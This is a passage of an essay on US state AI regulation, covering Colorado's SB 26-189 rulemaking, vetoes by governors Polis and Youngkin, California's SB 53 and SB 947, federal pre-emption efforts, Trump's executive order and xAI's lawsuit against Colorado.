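SB 26-189 requires Weiser to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. It also allows him to clarify when an output "materially influences" a decision, which affects how many systems the law covers. His office released a first draft of the rules on 11 August 2026. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), that draft would extend duties to "midstream" developers. A revised draft followed on 6 October. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October.

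The most important dispute is over the October draft's presumption that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. A company can rebut this, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the presumption would "by design" catch a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool. That is true, and good tools and good reviewers should often agree. But the company holds nearly all the evidence of how it reached a decision, so without some presumption any employer could say that its recruiter decided independently.

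The draft would also require deployers to name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker, court or former employer. The Chamber wants deployers to be able to name only categories of sources, and says that tracing every source may be impossible for companies with many vendors. But the statute lists "types, categories, and sources" separately, which weakens the Chamber's case. An applicant who wants to correct a false criminal record also needs to know which database it came from.

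At the hearing, business groups asked for more time to comply, Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported, and the Chamber proposed at least 12 months after the final rules are published. Weiser's department offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. EPIC and two other consumer groups called the draft a positive step, but EPIC's lawyer testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Enforcement may be limited in any case. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would take two-fifths of one employee's time. The court order in the xAI case also covers the replacement law.

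### Polis's veto on surveillance pricing

On 2 June 2026, less than three weeks after signing SB 26-189, Polis vetoed House Bill 26-1210, which would have banned companies from using personal data and algorithms to set individual prices or wages. Critics call this practice surveillance pricing. Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) gives examples such as a plane ticket that costs more for someone who has been researching the destination, and different payouts to two drivers for the same ride.

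Polis supported action against price gouging but thought the bill covered "any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount", and so would punish lower prices as well as higher ones. He also said SB 26-189 made it redundant, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

The first reason has some merit. If a shop offers a discount to half its customers, the other half pay more, and a legislature that wants to ban only the surcharge has to decide what the normal price was. The sponsors had tried to address this by exempting loyalty and rewards programmes, and EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) replied to Polis that the bill protected a long list of discounts. Maryland's solution the same year was to ban only practices that raise prices, and only in grocery stores.

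The claim that SB 26-189 makes HB 26-1210 redundant is much weaker. SB 26-189 covers prices only in fields such as housing, lending and insurance, and only where worse terms are likely to limit a person's access. It doesn't cover groceries or plane tickets. Its employment provisions require an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, so they probably don't cover drivers who work as contractors. Even where SB 26-189 applies, it requires the company to explain a price that HB 26-1210 would have banned.

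The veto fits Polis's wider record of signing AI bills that require disclosure much more readily than ones that prohibit a use. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that he also rejected, for the second year running, a bill requiring human drivers in autonomous commercial vehicles, after legislators refused his office's proposal to limit it to cases such as school buses and hazardous cargo.

### California's second attempt at a frontier law

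When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would work with a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, on guardrails for advanced AI. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. It also favoured outside evaluation of models. It described training compute as a usable first filter for deciding whom to regulate, but said it was best combined with other measures.

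Senator Wiener built much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law includes lighter versions of several of SB 1047's duties. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 1047 would have set a single 72-hour limit. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, as SB 1047 would have done.

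SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability, a yearly independent audit and identity checks at computing clusters, as well as its Board of Frontier Models. It also omits SB 1047's strongest provision, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a developer describes how it will judge such risks and then makes the judgement itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 tied its largest penalties to the cost of training.

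SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed it even though it still excludes small, specialised models, the gap he had given as his main reason for vetoing the earlier bill. The report may have persuaded him that a compute threshold was good enough to start with. The duties may also have bothered him more in 2024 than his message suggested, since they changed the most.

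### From SB 7 to SB 947

Newsom reversed himself more quickly on AI in the workplace. In October 2025 he vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker, required human review when they relied primarily on one, and made them notify workers about the systems they used. Newsom agreed that such systems could harm workers but thought the notice requirements covered even innocuous tools. He also wanted the state to first see how well the new privacy regulations on automated decisions worked.

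On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, the successor to SB 7. His office's announcement, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes a ban on relying only on AI to discipline or fire workers, which was SB 7's central rule. The regulations Newsom had wanted to evaluate do not apply to automated decisions until January 2027, so he could not have acted on evidence of how they worked. Politics is a likelier explanation. Public worry about AI had grown, unions had kept up the pressure, and Newsom told reporters that day, "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership", according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

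He also signed a law on software that helps clinicians make decisions. Its developers must make reasonable efforts to limit any bias that they know about or could foresee. Colorado had repealed a similar but much broader duty four months earlier.

### AB 1018, SB 813 and the September order

California's closest counterpart to the Colorado and Virginia bills was AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have required developers to test systems used for consequential decisions and given people notice and a chance to appeal. It passed the Assembly in June 2025 but stalled in the Senate that September, so Newsom did not have to decide on it that year. Accounts of what happened to it in 2026 conflict, but it has probably not become law. None of the measures that Newsom's office highlighted on his last day to sign bills resembles it, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan compared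 Colorado's law with California's privacy regulations, not with any such statute.

As Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it, SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, says that California enacted the bill in 2026. Newsom's office did not highlight it on 30 September either, and a single report on a minor news site is not enough to confirm that it became law.

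Newsom also issued an executive order on 18 September 2026. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that it told state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. ABC News describes a more modest order, which requires the state to consult experts on better oversight. An executive order can direct agencies, but it cannot give them powers over AI companies that the legislature has not granted, and the next governor can withdraw it. Newsom left open the possibility of calling a special session to pass more laws.

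### Virginia after the veto

Youngkin signed HB 2124, another bill by Delegate Maldonado, in 2025. It addressed AI-generated images, audio and video used for fraud or defamation, but did not protect people whom software had turned down for a job or loan. The House sustained his veto of HB 2094 that April, ending the bill's chances for that session. In July, Youngkin issued an executive order for the state to use AI to find regulations it could cut, consistent with the view of AI and regulation in his veto message.

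Virginia governors cannot serve two terms in a row. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026, after an election in which her party went from 51 House seats to 64. A bill like HB 2094 would no longer face a Republican governor, but it would still have to satisfy the technology industry and EPIC, which opposed the 2025 version for opposite reasons.

### The next officeholders

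Newsom's second and final term ends in January 2027. Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, and Steve Hilton, a Republican, ran in the November election to succeed him. The winner will inherit SB 53, the new workplace laws and whatever the agencies have produced under the September order.

Polis and Attorney General Weiser both leave office on 12 January 2027. Colorado has spent more than two years rewriting its AI law, and if SB 26-189 takes effect on schedule, they will oversee it for eleven days. Weiser's assurance that the state will focus on egregious violations does not bind his successor, who will decide how strictly to enforce the law.

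## State rules or a single federal rule

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal one (pre-emption). Polis asked for this in the letter explaining why he was signing SB 24-205. His main reason, which industry shares, was that companies struggle to follow a "patchwork" of differing state rules.

### One hiring tool in four states

Suppose an employer uses one ranking tool to hire in Denver, Los Angeles, Hartford and Richmond. If current laws take effect on schedule, its position in early 2027 will be roughly this:

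| State | What the employer owes applicants |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Notice, an explanation within 30 days of a rejection, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| California | Duties under the state's privacy regulations, but only if the ranking substantially replaces a recruiter's judgement |
| Connecticut | Detailed disclosures from October 2027; until then, mainly a rule that using software is no defence to a discrimination claim |
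| Virginia | None of HB 2094's duties, because Youngkin vetoed it; ordinary discrimination law applies |

The Connecticut rules come from a June 2026 act that, according to Mills, takes effect in stages, so the employer must keep track of several start dates. It must also know how heavily its Los Angeles recruiters rely on the ranking to tell whether California's regulations apply. For a small company without a lawyer, working out the rules might cost more than complying with them.

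None of these rules contradicts another, however, so the employer could adopt the strictest version of each duty everywhere and run a single process. This would cost less than four separate systems. A better objection to state regulation than the paperwork is that Colorado's legislature would then, in effect, have written the rules for job applicants in Virginia, whose governor rejected a similar bill.

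Supporters of pre-emption often want lighter rules as well as uniform ones. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and that a federal framework must pre-empt state law. The R Street Institute credits American leadership in technology to federal policy from the mid-1990s, which largely kept states from regulating computing and online commerce. But that policy was both uniform and permissive, so its success doesn't show which of the two mattered. Many who complain about the patchwork would oppose a strict national law, even though it would also end the patchwork.

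Supporters of state rules reply that states are regulating AI because Congress has not. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) notes that both Democratic and Republican states were writing laws on AI harms, and argues that state attorneys general matter more when federal oversight is absent. States can also try out rules before others copy them. Colorado's 2024 law is an awkward example because it never took effect. Other legislatures could learn from it how hard such a law is to draft and defend, but not whether impact assessments reduce discrimination. Still, a federal ban on enforcing state laws would stop every state from finding out, and Congress would then have to write a national rule with very little evidence.

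### The governors and the 2025 moratorium

In his signing statement, Polis called for "a needed cohesive federal approach" that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators". A year later, Congress considered a much blunter approach. On 13 May 2025, a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* by Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The Senate's version, published in June, made a ten-year moratorium a condition of receiving certain federal broadband funds. Neither version required Congress to pass its own protections first.

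When Reason Foundation asked about reports that Polis supported the moratorium, his office replied that the best course was "a strong national policy governing AI consumer protection that supersedes state law". It added that he was "supportive of pre-empting state law for several years" to give Congress time to devise "a true 50-state solution".

That is narrower than an endorsement of the House text, whose ten-year pause is longer than "several" years usually means. The office described the pause as a way to reach national consumer protections but did not make it conditional on Congress passing them. If Congress had passed none, Coloradans would have had neither a federal AI law nor an enforceable state one during the pause. Polis had also just failed to get the state law delayed through Colorado's legislature. On 5 May he had joined Attorney General Weiser and several members of Congress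 in asking legislators to postpone it until January 2027, but they had not.

Polis and Weiser had both long favoured national standards, but they disagreed about whether Congress should block state laws before it had anything to replace them with. *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* urged members to reject a "blanket and broad moratorium" and develop a considered federal framework instead. Weiser had said in 2019 that a comprehensive federal privacy law would be the best outcome.

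The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strike the moratorium from the budget bill. By December Polis still backed a national framework but was more hopeful about state law. He told Axios (*Colorado bucks Trump's AI order*, 2025) that he was encouraged Colorado could get its law right with a new bill in 2026.

Newsom's position is closer to Weiser's than to Polis's. In his veto of SB 1047, he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. When he signed SB 53 a year later, he wrote that California would need to align its rules with national standards if those were at least as protective. The moratorium would not have met that condition, because it would have stopped the state from enforcing a law like SB 53 without offering any such standard. Newsom also criticized President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, accusing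 Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, of running a con. In September 2026 he signed more AI laws, citing the lack of federal leadership.

Youngkin did not mention pre-emption in his veto message. His complaint about the burden on small firms resembles the patchwork argument, but a governor can think a state bill too burdensome and still want the state to make that choice. His position can't be inferred from his party either. Two other Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed pre-emption when it returned to the agenda in late 2025, and both stressed the states' role in protecting consumers while there are no federal rules (IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*).

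### Trump's executive order

By 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt, this time through the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump publicly supported the idea the next day, and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365.

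*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the order, names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and claims that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That reading is doubtful, because a ranking of applicants is a prediction about who will do well, and an employer can revise it without stating anything false. The claim is stronger for a statistical forecast, such as the chance that a borrower will default, if a company changed an accurate figure to equalise results between groups.

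A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works through federal agencies:

- The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allows.
- Other agencies had to consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce them.
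- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

The order also told White House advisers to draft a pre-emption law for Congress. The draft could not override state laws on child safety, on data centre infrastructure apart from general permitting reforms, or on a state's own use of AI.

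Experts who briefed state legislators in January 2026 thought the order would create administrative obstacles for states but would probably face legal challenges, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*. The FTC's statement was more than two months late when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, reviewed the order's progress. The litigation task force succeeded sooner because a company had already sued Colorado.

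### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to stop him from enforcing SB 24-205. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes four constitutional claims:

- **Free speech.** The law would make xAI alter what its chatbot, Grok, writes so that it matched Colorado's views on race and other subjects.
- **Interstate commerce.** The law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, so it regulated work done entirely in other states and burdened commerce far more than it helped Colorado.
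- **Vagueness.** The law did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system", which invited arbitrary enforcement.
- **Equal protection.** The law's definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so it allowed unequal treatment that the state liked.

To have the right to sue, xAI had to show that the law covered it, so it argued that Grok was a high-risk system because recruiters could use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers could use it in underwriting. A maker of general-purpose models would normally want to argue that its models were not high-risk. xAI also said the penalty could reach $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection law.

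The commerce claim restates the patchwork argument as a constitutional one. It faces a difficult precedent. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. The speech claim is more plausible for Grok's conversational text than for a score an employer uses to reject an applicant, since the state can punish discriminatory hiring however the employer made the decision.

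xAI also used Polis's signing statement against the law. The complaint quotes his warning that a patchwork of state rules could "hamper innovation and deter competition", and it presents him and Weiser as having repeatedly acknowledged that the law was flawed. Those were objections to the law as policy. Neither man had called it unconstitutional, and a law can be badly designed and still be valid.

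The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April. This was the Trump administration's first move in court against state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The Justice Department (2026) relied on equal protection alone. Like xAI, it objected to the exception for diversity. It also objected to the requirement that companies prevent unintentional unequal effects, on the grounds that a developer would have to discriminate by race or sex to even out the results, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

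Polis had also disliked the law's focus on results "regardless of intent", but the department's argument goes much further. If a state may not require companies to avoid unintentional unequal effects, long-standing federal rules on housing and employment could be unconstitutional for the same reason. The objection to the diversity exception is narrower, and a court could accept it without affecting those rules.

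### What the court ordered

When asked to stop enforcement, Weiser agreed to a temporary pause. The joint motion, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), stated that he did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until his office had finished writing rules for it. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on 27 April.

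The Washington Legal Foundation wrote that the court "fully blocked enforcement" and counted the case as the task force's first win, while Proskauer called Chung's order an injunction. Chung granted the pause because both sides wanted it and it would save them the cost of litigating. The two-page *Minute Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Colorado contains no ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

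The pause is nevertheless broad, barring the attorney general from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, against xAI or anyone else. It covers SB 24-205 and "any legislation replacing or amending" it from the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The pause then lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

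Whether the order protects a company depends on when the violation happens. Suppose Colorado adopts its rules on 1 January 2027, xAI files on 29 January, and the court decides against xAI on 1 April. An employer that fails in February to tell applicants about its ranking tool would break the law, because SB 26-189 will be in effect. But the attorney general could never pursue the employer for it, only for violations from 16 April onward. The order applies to Weiser in his official capacity, so it will also bind his successor.

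xAI will have a harder case against the new law. SB 26-189 dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of both the speech claim and the Justice Department's objection. The company could still argue that Colorado is regulating businesses in other states, or that the required notices and explanations compel speech.

Federal pressure does not explain most of Colorado's rewrite. Polis had wanted one since 2024, and his working group published its proposal on 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued. The pause removed the most urgent reason to act, the 30 June start date, yet legislators introduced SB 26-189 four days later and passed it within two weeks. The lawsuit's clearest effect is that the replacement law will initially carry no penalty for violations.

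### Pre-emption bills in Congress

In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single, fairly light set of national rules (Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026)). Members of Congress have since proposed several versions of their own.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its term is much closer to Polis's "several years" than the 2025 moratorium's was. The draft would probably threaten SB 53, which regulates developers, more than Colorado's duties on employers and landlords.

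Obernolte followed it on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, incident reporting, independent audits and catastrophic risk assessments (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Much of this resembles SB 53, and the audit requirement resembles one in SB 1047 that California later dropped. The bill gives some support to the view that states can work out rules for others to adopt, even though its sponsors want to end the patchwork of state laws.

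In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal power to block a release would be stronger than anything in SB 53, so a bill like this could meet Newsom's condition for frontier models. Whether it protected job applicants as well as Colorado's law does would depend on which state rules it overrode and what replaced them.

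There was still no federal AI law in October 2026, as Mills noted. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
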